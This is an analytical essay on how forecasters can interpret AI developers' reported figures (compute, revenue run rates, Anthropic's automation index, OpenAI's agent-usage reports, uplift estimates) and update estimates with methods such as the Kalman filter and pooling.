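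Anthropic's capacity is harder to estimate. OpenAI, a competitor, estimated in an internal memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which is over 70% of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right, because the bill covers the whole year and Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending may have risen steeply late in the year.

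The choice of unit also affects a forecast. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the world's AI computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 over one recent year when measured by ordinary chip speed, but its capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6. The second measure is more useful for forecasting how many agents companies can run.

### What Anthropic counts as safety compute

Mint reported that in Anthropic's sample week in July, safety work took about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research and development. If the AI-driven compute is part of the total, Anthropic's models can't have been directing much more than half of its research compute that week, since 12% of the AI-driven compute can't exceed 6% of the total.

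Ghaffary soon repeated the figure with a different definition, writing that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". Monitoring is only one kind of safety work, and research compute is only part of the company's computing resources. If Anthropic used half its compute for research, as OpenAI did in 2025, 6% of research compute would be 3% of its total compute.

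The share also depends on how the company classifies work that serves both safety and capability. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully, for example, makes it safer and easier to sell. Suppose 6% of research compute goes to safety alone and another 10% serves both purposes. The company could report 6%, 11% or 16%, depending on whether it leaves the mixed work out, splits it evenly or counts all of it.

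Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic calls its estimates conservative, which would be consistent with leaving out doubtful cases. The company also warns that some safety research needs people more than chips. A forecaster who wants a trend in safety effort needs the rule for classifying mixed work and at least one more week of data measured by the same rule.

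### Revenue, commitments and spending

A run rate can be twice a company's actual revenue for the year. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion, whereas its own optimistic projection that December, reported by The Information and used by Epoch AI, put revenue for the year at $4.5 billion. Some of this gap is just what growth does. If a run rate multiplies by g over a year at a steady pace and ends at R, then adding up the revenue along the way gives:

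revenue over the year = R × (1 − 1/g) ÷ ln g

With R at $9 billion and g at 10 (Epoch's figure for Anthropic's growth in 2025), the year's revenue would be $3.5 billion. The projection was $1 billion higher. Growth may have come earlier in the year than a steady pace would imply, or the two figures may count different things.

Run rates are more current than annual revenue, which helps a forecaster estimate present demand, but they are also noisier. If a company multiplies one month's revenue by 12, a one-off payment of $100 million adds $1.2 billion to the run rate.

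Two developers with identical sales through cloud partners can also report different revenues, because they may account for the partner's share differently. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a developer's model and the cloud company keeps $20. The developer records revenue of $100 and a cost of $20 under gross accounting, or revenue of $80 under net accounting. Either method can be legitimate, depending on who controls the service before the customer receives it.

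The effect on growth is smaller. Suppose customers' payments double from $10 billion to $20 billion while the share made through cloud partners rises from 20% to 60%. Gross revenue doubles, and net revenue grows from $9.6 billion to $17.6 billion, or 1.8 times. The error matters less for tracking one company than for ranking two companies by size.

Forecasts should discount a developer's spending commitments both because they may not be met and because they take time to produce working compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest developers plan infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far beyond their current profits. Even money that a company has already spent may not buy chips that are running today. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that some of the big cloud companies' capital spending goes to leases and power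 contracts for future data centres. An announced contract is evidence of what a developer expects to need, but it may add nothing to this year's compute.

Spending on compute is closer to the quantity being forecast. In November, Epoch AI estimated that it was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Annualised, the quarterly figure is almost $40 billion, about 92 times the 2023 figure after a little over three years. That is slightly more than fourfold growth a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate.

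Recent growth may be much faster than the average. Press reports put Anthropic's spending at around $3 billion in the first quarter, so reaching nearly $10 billion by the third would mean growth at an annualized rate of about 11x. But the two figures may not cover the same costs, and two quarters is too short a period to extrapolate very far from.

Converting spending into computing power requires a price. Epoch AI estimates that chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, four times the money would buy about 5.2 times the compute. But in May Epoch also reported that rental prices had risen by about 30% in 2026 because supply was tight. At those prices, four times the money buys only about 3.1 times the compute. The forecaster wants to know whether Anthropic's research is getting more resources or just costing more, and can't tell from the spending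 figure alone.

### How Anthropic's automation index works

Anthropic's 26% figure comes from its R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5. At AL0, people do the work without AI. At AL3, an AI system performs large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it works without people. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. By then, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

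To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sorted the tasks into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them in the finest tier. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels.

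Because the headline figure counts only work that has reached AL4, it can change a lot even when the underlying change is steady. Suppose tasks lie along the automation scale in a bell curve that moves at a constant speed. For the share above the AL4 line to rise from 1% to 26%, the curve has to move about 1.7 standard deviations. If it moved the same distance over the next six months, the share would reach 85%, and a third such move would take it almost to 100%. The constant speed would therefore produce gains of 25, 59 and then 15 percentage points, which looks like a burst of progress followed by a slowdown.

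Under the bell-curve model, a steady pace would bring the share to about 58% within three months of August. The earlier forecast treated a share above 45% as a strong sign of acceleration. If the model is roughly right, the share will probably exceed 45% whether or not progress is accelerating, and the table of conditional forecasts needs different probabilities. The model could also be wrong, since some kinds of research work may be much harder to hand over than the rest, in which case the share would level off early.

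Grading errors can also bias the figure. In August at least 64% of the work was graded AL3, just below the headline category. If the grader had mistaken one in ten AL3 tasks for AL4 and made no other errors, the true share led by Claude would have been 19%, or 10% if it had mistaken one in five. Such errors matter less in a comparison over time if the grader and the mix of borderline tasks stay the same. But a new Claude model will probably do the grading at some point, and part of the next change in the figure could then come from the switch in graders.

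Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. A sample of tasks graded by people would help to measure that risk. The task list may also represent other months poorly. A list drawn from July reflects work done when agents were already in wide use, and their low cost may have led staff to take on small jobs that nobody would have bothered with in February.

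### OpenAI's two reports, line by line

OpenAI's reports of September and November look like two editions of one series, but most of the lines changed between them.

| Measure | September report | November report | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' running time | 3.1 agent-workdays per workday of human labour, mid-August | 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, October | The denominator |
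| Median researcher's daily use, at list prices | Over $600, mid-August | $1,500 in September, $2,400 in October | Probably nothing |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000, mid-August | $11,000 in September, $23,000 in October | Probably nothing |
| Success rate | Rising from January to July, human help allowed | 23% to 46% (two to four hours) and 13% to 35% (four to eight), March to October, agents alone | The meaning of success |
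| Kinds of work | How much text agents produced for each | Success rate for each, August to October | The quantity |
| Agents running at once | A growing share of researchers run four or more | Over two-thirds run four or more, over 10% run at least 16 | Exact shares added |
| Results of research | Experiments per active experimenter, a record in August | Capabilities index, 16.4 points a year | The quantity |

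The first line shows how much the choice of denominator can change a growth estimate. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. eWeek converts September's figure of 3.1 into 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, which is possible because several agents can run at once. November's figure of 5.7 averages the agents' time over all seven days of the week, so a researcher who works five of those days has 5.7 × 7 ÷ 5, or about 8.0, agent-workdays per human workday. On that basis, agent time grew by a factor of 2.6 between August and October, compared with 1.8 if the two reported figures are compared directly.

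If a researcher works 60 hours a week, or 7.5 standard workdays, the converted figure falls to 5.3. The conversion is still consistent with OpenAI's statement in September that agents' total running time stayed below human labour until June. Infobae reports that November's measure had risen 11-fold since May, from about 0.5, which converts to 0.7 agent-workdays per human workday.

The average also hides the spread between people. In October, usage by a researcher at the 90th percentile cost nearly ten times the median. If usage follows the lopsided, lognormal distribution common for spending, the average would be almost five times the median, so few researchers' usage would be close to the average. "Researcher" is also a broad term. In September, OpenAI used it for every member of its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

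Readers can also mistake which output has grown. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that "output for the typical research employee" has risen 124-fold since December. The figure appears in a passage about use of agents, and it is hard to believe that anyone's research output rose that much in nine months.

The success rates look closer to what forecasters want. For September's version, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at tasks from its researchers and estimate how long a person would have needed. OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 100 tasks ended in 40 successes, 40 failures and 20 uncertain outcomes, the published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.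 November's rates count a task as a success only if the agent finished it on its own, so the two sets of rates can't be treated as one trend.

The main difficulty within the November series is that, as OpenAI itself cautions, researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If agents consistently succeeded at 70% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones, their overall success rate would be 23% when routine tasks made up 22% of what researchers delegated. If researchers then learned what agents are good at and raised that share to 60%, the overall rate would rise to 46%. Such a shift could account for the whole reported rise even if the agents never improved.

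OpenAI's data make some shift of this kind plausible. In September it reported notable growth in the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring training runs. In November, agents did best on those tasks, with success rates of 72% and 79%. OpenAI grouped tasks by estimated length, which removes part of the effect. The bias could also run the other way, since OpenAI found that staff were delegating longer and more high-level tasks over time. If agents improve quickly, staff may give them harder work, and the success rate would then understate their progress.

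Holding the mix of tasks fixed would separate improvement in the agents from changes in the tasks they are given. OpenAI would multiply each kind of task's share in March by October's success rate for that kind, then add up the results. Subtracting March's overall success rate from this total would show how much agents improved at the March workload. The kinds of task would still have to be narrow enough that researchers couldn't pick the easy cases within each one.

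Doubling the success rate may also help less in practice than it sounds. The failure rate on two-to-four-hour tasks fell from 77% to 54%, a relative drop of 30%. For a researcher who has to check every result and redo the failures, that 30% may be closer to the time saved.

### From more output to uplift

Uplift is how many times more productive a person or team is with AI than without it. In June Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and many readers took this figure as a measure of uplift. Uplift must be smaller than 8, because researchers do more than write code. If half of a job is coding and the other half doesn't speed up, even instant coding can only double the pace at which people finish the job. At Anthropic, human review of code became the new bottleneck, according to The Next Web's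 *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much smaller. He used a standard formula from economics in which a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else:

output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)

Here *a* is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. If code rises 8-fold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. He found that the answer hardly changes if code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other than this formula assumes. If they are hard to substitute, researchers must have moved much of their time to other work, and that work then grew as well.

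The formula treats every line of code as equally useful. In METR's earlier trial, software developers who could use AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code for their tasks, though the estimate comes from ten developers and could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. One of Kwa's colleagues objected that code might be 1.5 times wordier and that about half of it might have very little value. The table shows what these assumptions imply for the overall pace of research. The last row uses Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that overall speed is uplift to the power of 0.55 when computing power stays fixed.

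| | All code equally useful | Code 1.83 times wordier | Colleague's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in useful code | 8 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Researcher uplift | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Overall pace of research | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Kwa estimates researcher uplift at about 2.5 and thinks it is probably above 2, though others at METR disagree. His calculation could also be too low, since it counts only AI's speedup of coding. It seems safe to conclude that, on these assumptions, an 8-fold rise in code is consistent with research going between 1.3 and 1.8 times as fast, and that a forecaster who used 8 as the acceleration factor would be far off.

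Asking people how much AI helps them does not solve the problem. In the same METR trial, from early 2025, researchers randomly chose which real tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI on. The developers took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, overestimating their uplift by a factor of more than 1.4. They also wrote more code with AI, so both the output measure and the self-reports wrongly indicated a speedup.

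The trial's 19% slowdown is not an estimate for agents in late 2026. The trial used tools from early 2025, some of the slowdown came from inexperience with them, and METR (2026) has since gathered newer data on how AI affects developers' speed. The size of the error in self-reports does carry over. METR raised the same concern when it later reviewed an Anthropic staff survey, and also pointed to the small sample and the framing of the questions. It judged that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk (METR, 2026).

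Selection bias can add to the error. In a forum post, wunan cites self-reported uplift from an Anthropic system card, the document that accompanies a new model. The median was 2 and the mean was above 3, but the respondents were heavy users, who presumably use AI so much because it helps them more than it helps others.

OpenAI's November survey asked 101 research staff a better question: what would they give up to keep their coding agents for three months? The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, separately, 30% of its computing power. If a team would do equally well with the agents and 60% of its people, the agents multiply its labour by 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. By Greenblatt's rule, that would speed up research 1.3 times. The same rule gives computing power an exponent of 0.45, so the answer about compute implies a speedup of only 1.2 times. The two results are close to each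 other and well below what the growth in agent time might suggest, but both rely on staff guessing about a trade they didn't have to make.

Answers to other survey questions are already close to the maximum. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024, so a much better model next year could raise that count by only one.

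### Several figures from one source

The five rising figures in OpenAI's November report amount to fewer than five independent pieces of evidence for rapid progress, because they share many of their errors. Both success rates depend on how researchers choose tasks, and the figures for running time, spending and agents running at once all reflect the same growth in use.

Suppose n figures have equally large errors and every pair of errors has a correlation of r. They are then worth as much as this number of independent figures:

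effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With five figures and a correlation of 0.6, the effective number is 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more figures of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7.

If each of the five figures alone has a likelihood ratio of 2, multiplying all five gives a ratio of 32. That would raise the forecaster's 20% on the hypothesis that capabilities are advancing at least twice as fast as in 2024 to 89%. If the errors follow bell curves and all five figures point equally strongly the same way, the correct ratio is only about 2.8 (2 raised to the effective number of figures), which raises the forecast to 41%.

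Forecasters rarely know how correlated the errors in different figures are, but they can ask what single mistake would make several figures wrong. If changes in delegation could explain both success rates, the two should count as little more than one piece of evidence. A figure that the mistake would not affect deserves more weight, even if it is less impressive. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that no single metric of research automation is perfect, but that different metrics can make up for each other's weaknesses.

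Figures from different publishers can share errors too. When Epoch AI tested whether AI capabilities had accelerated, it found acceleration on three of four measures, but those three all centred on programming and mathematics. If developers have recently concentrated on those two fields, the three measures could rise together without equally fast progress elsewhere. Similarly, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside judgement based on evidence from inside Anthropic. A forecaster who has already updated on Anthropic's automation index should treat METR's estimate as partly independent evidence.

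## Carrying an estimate from one report to the next

A forecaster who follows a developer over several reports already has an estimate when the next one arrives, and has to decide how far to move it. The standard rule for this is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. The forecaster keeps two numbers, an estimate and its variance, and repeats four steps:

1. Move the old estimate forward to the date of the new data, at the growth rate the forecaster expects. This is the forecast.
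2. Add variance for the time that has passed, because growth may have differed from what the forecaster expected.
3. Subtract the forecast from the reported figure to get the surprise.
4. Move the forecast by a fraction of the surprise, the gain.

In formulas:

gain = forecast variance ÷ (forecast variance + report variance)

new estimate = forecast + gain × surprise

new variance = (1 − gain) × forecast variance

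The report variance measures how far figures of this kind usually are from the target quantity. The gain is 1 when the figures are exact, so the forecaster adopts the reported figure, and close to 0 when they are very noisy, so the forecast barely moves. The worked example below uses natural logarithms, where a standard deviation of 0.10 means an error of about 10%.

### Anthropic's run rate in 2026

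Anthropic has stated its run rate often enough in 2026 to try this out. Willison (2026) collected several of the company's statements: about $9 billion at the end of 2025, above $30 billion on 6 April, and past $47 billion in May. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, the company put its run rate at $14 billion in February. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* cites an unnamed source for a figure of over $65 billion at the end of July. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* cites company disclosures for about $71 billion on 30 September and $81 billion on 31 October.

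At the start of the year, a forecaster could reasonably have expected Anthropic's revenue to grow tenfold a year. According to Boursorama's *Introduction en bourse d'Anthropic*, revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. It grew 9.4-fold in 2024 and 11.9-fold in 2025.

For example, suppose a forecaster's estimate on 6 April is $30 billion, with a standard deviation of 0.10, or a variance of 0.01. Growth of 10x a year multiplies the estimate by 10^(52/365), or 1.39, over the 52 days to 28 May, so the forecast for that date is about $41.6 billion. If the forecaster adds a variance of 0.03 for those 52 days, the forecast variance is 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04, a standard deviation of 0.20. If the May report has a standard deviation of 0.10, the gain is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8.

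The stated $47 billion is about 0.12 above the forecast in logs. The forecaster raises the estimate by 0.8 of that gap, or roughly 10%, to about $45.9 billion. The variance falls to 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008, which is a standard deviation of 0.09.

The gain increases with the time since the last report. Under the same assumptions, it would be 0.58 after one week and 0.87 after 100 days.

The table applies the same assumptions to the whole year and treats each stated figure as a measurement, even where Anthropic said "over". The April step gives an estimate below $30 billion, which contradicts the company's statement, so the next step starts again from $30 billion.

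| Date | Stated ($ billion) | Forecast | Stated against forecast | Gain | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December | 9 | | | | 9.0 |
| 12 February | 14 | 11.8 | +19% | 0.78 | 13.5 |
| 6 April | Over 30 | 18.8 | +59% | 0.79 | 27.2, reset to 30.0 |
| 28 May | Over 47 | 41.6 | +13% | 0.80 | 45.9 |
| 31 July | Over 65 | 68.7 | −5% | 0.82 | 65.7 |
| 30 September | 71 | 96.5 | −26% | 0.81 | 75.2 |
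| 31 October | 81 | 91.4 | −11% | 0.72 | 83.8 |

The first three figures were above the forecast and the last three were below it. If 10x a year had been the right growth rate throughout, nobody could have predicted the sign of one surprise from the signs of the others. A run like this suggests that the assumed growth rate is wrong and that the forecaster should estimate it too.

The same gain formula works for the growth rate. Between the end of July and the end of October, the run rate rose by 0.22 in logs over a quarter of a year, or 0.87 a year, which is growth of 2.4x. An error of 0.10 in each of the two figures gives this measured rate a standard deviation of 0.56. A forecaster who began at 10x a year (2.30 in logs) with a standard deviation of 0.5 would have a gain of 0.44 and a new estimate of about 5.3x a year. The gain should be lower than 0.44, because the run rate also makes real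 jumps from month to month. A fuller Kalman filter updates the level and the growth rate together.

A growth rate measured over a short period should get a very small gain. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd discusses a jump in Anthropic's own capabilities index, where its model Claude Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two. He argues that one data point should hardly change the estimated trend. Suppose the trend is 14 points a year, give or take 4, and each model's score has an error of 2 points. The jump implies a rate of 42 points a year, but over two months the errors give that rate a standard deviation of 17. The gain is therefore about 0.05, and the estimated trend rises from 14 to 15.5 points a year.

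Investors may have reacted too strongly to Anthropic's slower third quarter. Sources had told Reuters that the company's run rate would reach $100 billion by the end of the year. In October, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reported that investors had cut their year-end forecasts to about $74 billion. This was presumably also a run rate, since recorded revenue for the first nine months was only $33 billion. By 31 October, the run rate was already $7 billion above the reduced forecast.

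Anthropic's method of calculating its run rate helps in setting the report variance. The company multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and a month of subscription fees by 12, according to its share prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). A 28-day window always contains four weekends, which removes one source of noise. But its midpoint is two weeks old, and sales growing 10x a year rise 9% in two weeks. Anthropic also warns that holidays can affect the figure. The $9 billion for the end of 2025 covers the Christmas period, so it may have been too low, which would overstate the growth to February.

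### Figures stated as "over"

Anthropic said that its run rate had crossed $47 billion. If that was true, the May estimate of $45.9 billion is too low. The formula treated $47 billion as a measurement that could be too high or too low, so it pulled the estimate toward a lower forecast. But "over $47 billion" is a lower bound, which needs a different calculation.

The simplest update is to delete everything in the forecast distribution below $47 billion. Before the statement, the forecaster gave a 27% chance to values above $47 billion. Those values now have all of the probability, and their median is $51.9 billion.

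This estimate is probably too high. If the run rate had reached $50 billion, Anthropic would surely have preferred to announce that. A forecaster who also rules out values above $50 billion gets a median of $48.4 billion. A company that names $47 billion is probably giving the latest whole billion it has passed, whereas "over $30 billion" could mean $33 billion.

The estimate of $45.9 billion would be possible if the forecaster were estimating the underlying level of demand, because four good weeks can lift a run rate above what customers will keep spending. Even then, the forecaster should calculate how probable a run rate above $47 billion would be at each level of demand, rather than treat the $47 billion lower bound as a measurement. With the same variances and no upper limit, this gives an estimate of about $51 billion for underlying demand.

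The surprise also depends on the date assigned to the figure. Anthropic announced at the end of May that its run rate had crossed $47 billion "earlier this month". If it did so on 14 May, the forecast to compare it with is $38.1 billion rather than $41.6 billion, and the surprise is 0.21 instead of 0.12. Growing at 10x a year, the run rate would then have reached about $51 billion by 28 May.

Companies also state their own forecasts as lower bounds. Anthropic told investors that its run rate would exceed $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Its run rate had already passed $47 billion in May, so the forecast ruled out almost nothing. Anthropic had also reportedly projected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and then recorded $11.56 billion. Its guidance may tend to be too low, but two cases are weak evidence.

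### Reports that arrive at different times

Economists have the same problem with gross domestic product. The official figure comes out weeks after a quarter ends, while surveys, employment counts and other indicators arrive throughout. In *Nowcasting*, Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2008) developed a method for estimating the current quarter's growth from a large set of these indicators and measuring how much each release changes the estimate. On any given day, some series run up to last month and others stop earlier, which they call a "jagged edge".

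The Kalman filter handles the gaps easily. When a figure is missing, the forecaster carries out only the first two steps, so the estimate moves along its expected path and the variance grows. When a figure arrives late, the forecaster updates the estimate for the date it describes and carries the result forward again. Reuters' source gave the end-of-July run rate in mid-August, so the figure belongs in the July estimate. Treating it as an August figure would make growth look slower than it was.

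Later versions of the method also split every change in the estimate into contributions:

change in estimate = sum of (weight × surprise) over the releases

Suppose a forecaster in early October expected Anthropic to record $22 billion in fourth-quarter revenue. On 14 October, Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, reported the first figure for third-quarter revenue, $16.8 billion. An amended prospectus on 2 November put third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion but gave no October revenue, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* noted. The October run rate followed on 10 November. The reported figures below are real, but the forecasts and weights are invented.

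| Release | Forecast ($ billion) | Reported | Surprise | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October, third-quarter revenue | 17.5 | 16.8 | −0.70 | 1.0 | −0.70 |
| 2 November, third-quarter revenue again | 16.8 | 16.96 | +0.16 | 1.0 | +0.16 |
| 10 November, run rate on 31 October | 77 | 81 | +4.0 | 0.2 | +0.80 |
| Total | | | | | +0.26 |

The run rate has a weight of 0.2 because a quarter is 0.25 of a year and the forecaster multiplies that by a gain of 0.8. Over the six weeks the forecast rises only from $22 billion to about $22.3 billion, because a bad surprise and a good one of similar size nearly cancel. Someone who compared only the two forecasts might conclude that the autumn's reports had contained no news.

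Each forecast in the table is the one the forecaster held just before that release. If the run rate had come out first, its share of the credit would have been different, but the final forecast would have been the same, as long as the model is linear and the forecaster uses the same data.

Indicators from outside the company can be added to the estimate in the same way, with smaller weights. On 4 November Epoch AI reported that the Google-designed AI chips Broadcom shipped in the third quarter had twice the total computing power of those it shipped in the second. This is relevant to how much Anthropic can sell, since it rents such chips from Google. But other customers use them too, and new chips take time to install.

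Later data can also improve estimates of the past, a process statisticians call smoothing. The July run rate rested on an unnamed source until Anthropic published its third-quarter revenue, which is about $68 billion when annualized. One would expect that figure if the run rate was a little above $65 billion in July and $71 billion in September. A forecaster who gave the July figure a large variance can now reduce that variance.

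Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, so the company will now report its recorded revenue every quarter, and more such checks should follow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) notes that the run rate, by contrast, is based on internal data that no outside party has verified.

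### Revisions

A publisher may later change a figure that the forecaster has already used. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise*, distinguish two kinds of revision. If first figures contain noise, then:

first figure = final figure + error

Unusually high first figures then tend to come down, and the forecaster should discount them from the start. If revisions are news, then:

final figure = first figure + information that arrived later

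In that case the first figure is already the best available guess, and nobody can predict which way the revision will go. Mankiw and Shapiro found that revisions to US gross national product were mostly news. To test a developer's figures, a forecaster would collect pairs of first and final values and check whether high first values usually fell. The figure for Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose by 1% between October and November, but one pair isn't enough for this test, and the earlier figure may have been approximate.

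There was a much larger revision to estimates of OpenAI's revenue this autumn. On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources for annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion. Nine days later, a source told Reuters that the September figure was almost $50 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) attributes the gap mainly to an attempt to match Anthropic's definition, which includes sales through cloud partners, unlike OpenAI's. Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* instead attributes it to investors adding 70% growth to their own August estimate of about $40 billion.

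On the first account, both numbers may be correct under different definitions, and on the second, the $70 billion was a mistake. OpenAI's quarterly sales provide a little evidence. According to figures from The Information in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*, OpenAI sold $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third. On OpenAI's narrower definition, a run rate of $70 billion would mean $5.8 billion of sales in September alone. That leaves $4.2 billion for July and August together, less than two average months of the previous quarter. Sales are very unlikely to have fallen and then nearly tripled in September.

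Revenue did not drop by $20 billion on either account, so the forecaster should not treat the $50 billion as a new month's figure. Suppose the forecast for September was $45 billion, with the same variances as before. The $70 billion claim would have moved it to $64 billion. Treating the correction as one more report would bring it down only to $57 billion. The forecaster should instead discard the $70 billion claim, go back to $45 billion and update on $50 billion, which gives $49 billion. This requires a record of the forecast before each report.

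Corrections to a whole series need the same treatment. METR publishes time horizons for AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, and recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. The correction changed the trend because it lowered recent values more than old ones, although the models were no worse than in February. For example, if a horizon had grown from one hour to five over 270 days, it would have doubled every 116 days. Cutting only the last value to four hours lengthens the doubling time to 135 days.

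The Epoch Capabilities Index changes less. When Epoch AI re-estimates it with new results, the scores of old models can shift. For example, OpenAI's o1 scores 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. At 14 points a year, that 0.4-point difference is about ten days of progress. A forecaster can avoid this small error by taking all the scores from one edition.

Mixing two versions of an index is riskier. Todd was told that Anthropic's version mistakenly gave the reference score of 130 to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original, which made its scores too high. Anyone who added those scores to the end of Epoch's series would have seen a jump in capabilities that came partly from the scaling error.

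### When a developer redefines a metric

A change in definition is easiest to handle when the developer publishes figures for the same period under both definitions. Suppose a measure is 100 for June under the old definition and 80 under the new one. The forecaster can multiply all the earlier values by 0.8 and continue the series. This adjustment is only approximate, because the ratio may have been different a year earlier.

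Without an overlap, the forecaster doesn't know how much of the first new figure comes from the change of definition. The variance of this unknown effect adds to the report variance. If the effect has a standard deviation of 0.3, the gain in the earlier example falls from 0.8 to 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.09), or 0.29. The second figure under the new definition is more useful than the first, because the effect largely cancels out when the forecaster subtracts one from the other.

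Forecasters should look for redefinitions even when nobody announces one. Anthropic's formula for its run rate seems to have stayed the same between May and November. The description that Willison (2026) quoted in May from Reuters Breakingviews, which attributed it to a person familiar with the matter, matches the one in November's prospectus. Even so, the run rate could slow for reasons that have little to do with ordinary customers' demand. Some revenue comes from developers who use Claude's answers to train their own models, and Anthropic is trying to limit this practice.

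### Learning about one developer from another

A report from Anthropic can also change an estimate for OpenAI. How much depends on the correlation between the forecaster's errors for the two companies: if Anthropic turns out to be higher than the forecaster thought, is OpenAI likely to be higher too? The rule, in logs, is:

change for OpenAI = correlation × (OpenAI's forecast standard deviation ÷ Anthropic's) × change for Anthropic

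In the May example, the report raised the estimate for Anthropic by about 10%. With equal standard deviations, the estimate for OpenAI rises by about 4% if the correlation is 0.4 and falls by about 2% if it is −0.2.

For revenue, the correlation could plausibly be positive or negative. A general rise in demand for AI increases both companies' revenue, but a customer who switches between them moves revenue from one to the other. For the pace of capability progress, the correlation is more likely to be positive, because developers buy similar chips and learn from each other's methods. The correlation should be close to zero when the surprise has a cause specific to one company, such as a new accounting rule.

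Growth rates call for a different kind of pooling. Each developer's own record is short, so the forecaster can pull its growth rate part of the way toward the average for all developers:

pooled rate = weight × own rate + (1 − weight) × average rate

weight = variance between developers ÷ (variance between developers + error variance of own rate)

The weight on each developer's own rate is close to 1 if developers really differ a lot, and close to 0 if most of the apparent difference is luck.

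Todd put Anthropic's revenue growth at 10x a year and OpenAI's at 3x to 4x, and asked whether Anthropic would slow to OpenAI's rate once it had no more market share to take. If OpenAI's rate is 3.5x, the geometric mean of the two rates is 5.9x. Weighting each company's own rate and that mean equally, again in logs, gives pooled forecasts of 7.7x for Anthropic and 4.6x for OpenAI.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, and OpenAI's grew by 49%, according to The Information. At those rates, they would grow 4.6x and 5.0x in a year. Pooling would have improved both forecasts, though one quarter is a weak test, and Anthropic's growth slowed even more than the pooled rate implied. Todd had also allowed for convergence in only one direction, but the two growth rates converged partly because OpenAI's rose, which the company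 attributed to the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

How cloud sales are counted can determine which company has the higher revenue level. Reuters calculated that half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through cloud partners. If that share still held in September, leaving those sales out, as OpenAI does, would lower Anthropic's run rate from $71 billion to about $35 billion, well below OpenAI's $50 billion. Subtracting only the partners' cut, which Reuters put at about 16% of those sales, would leave $65 billion.

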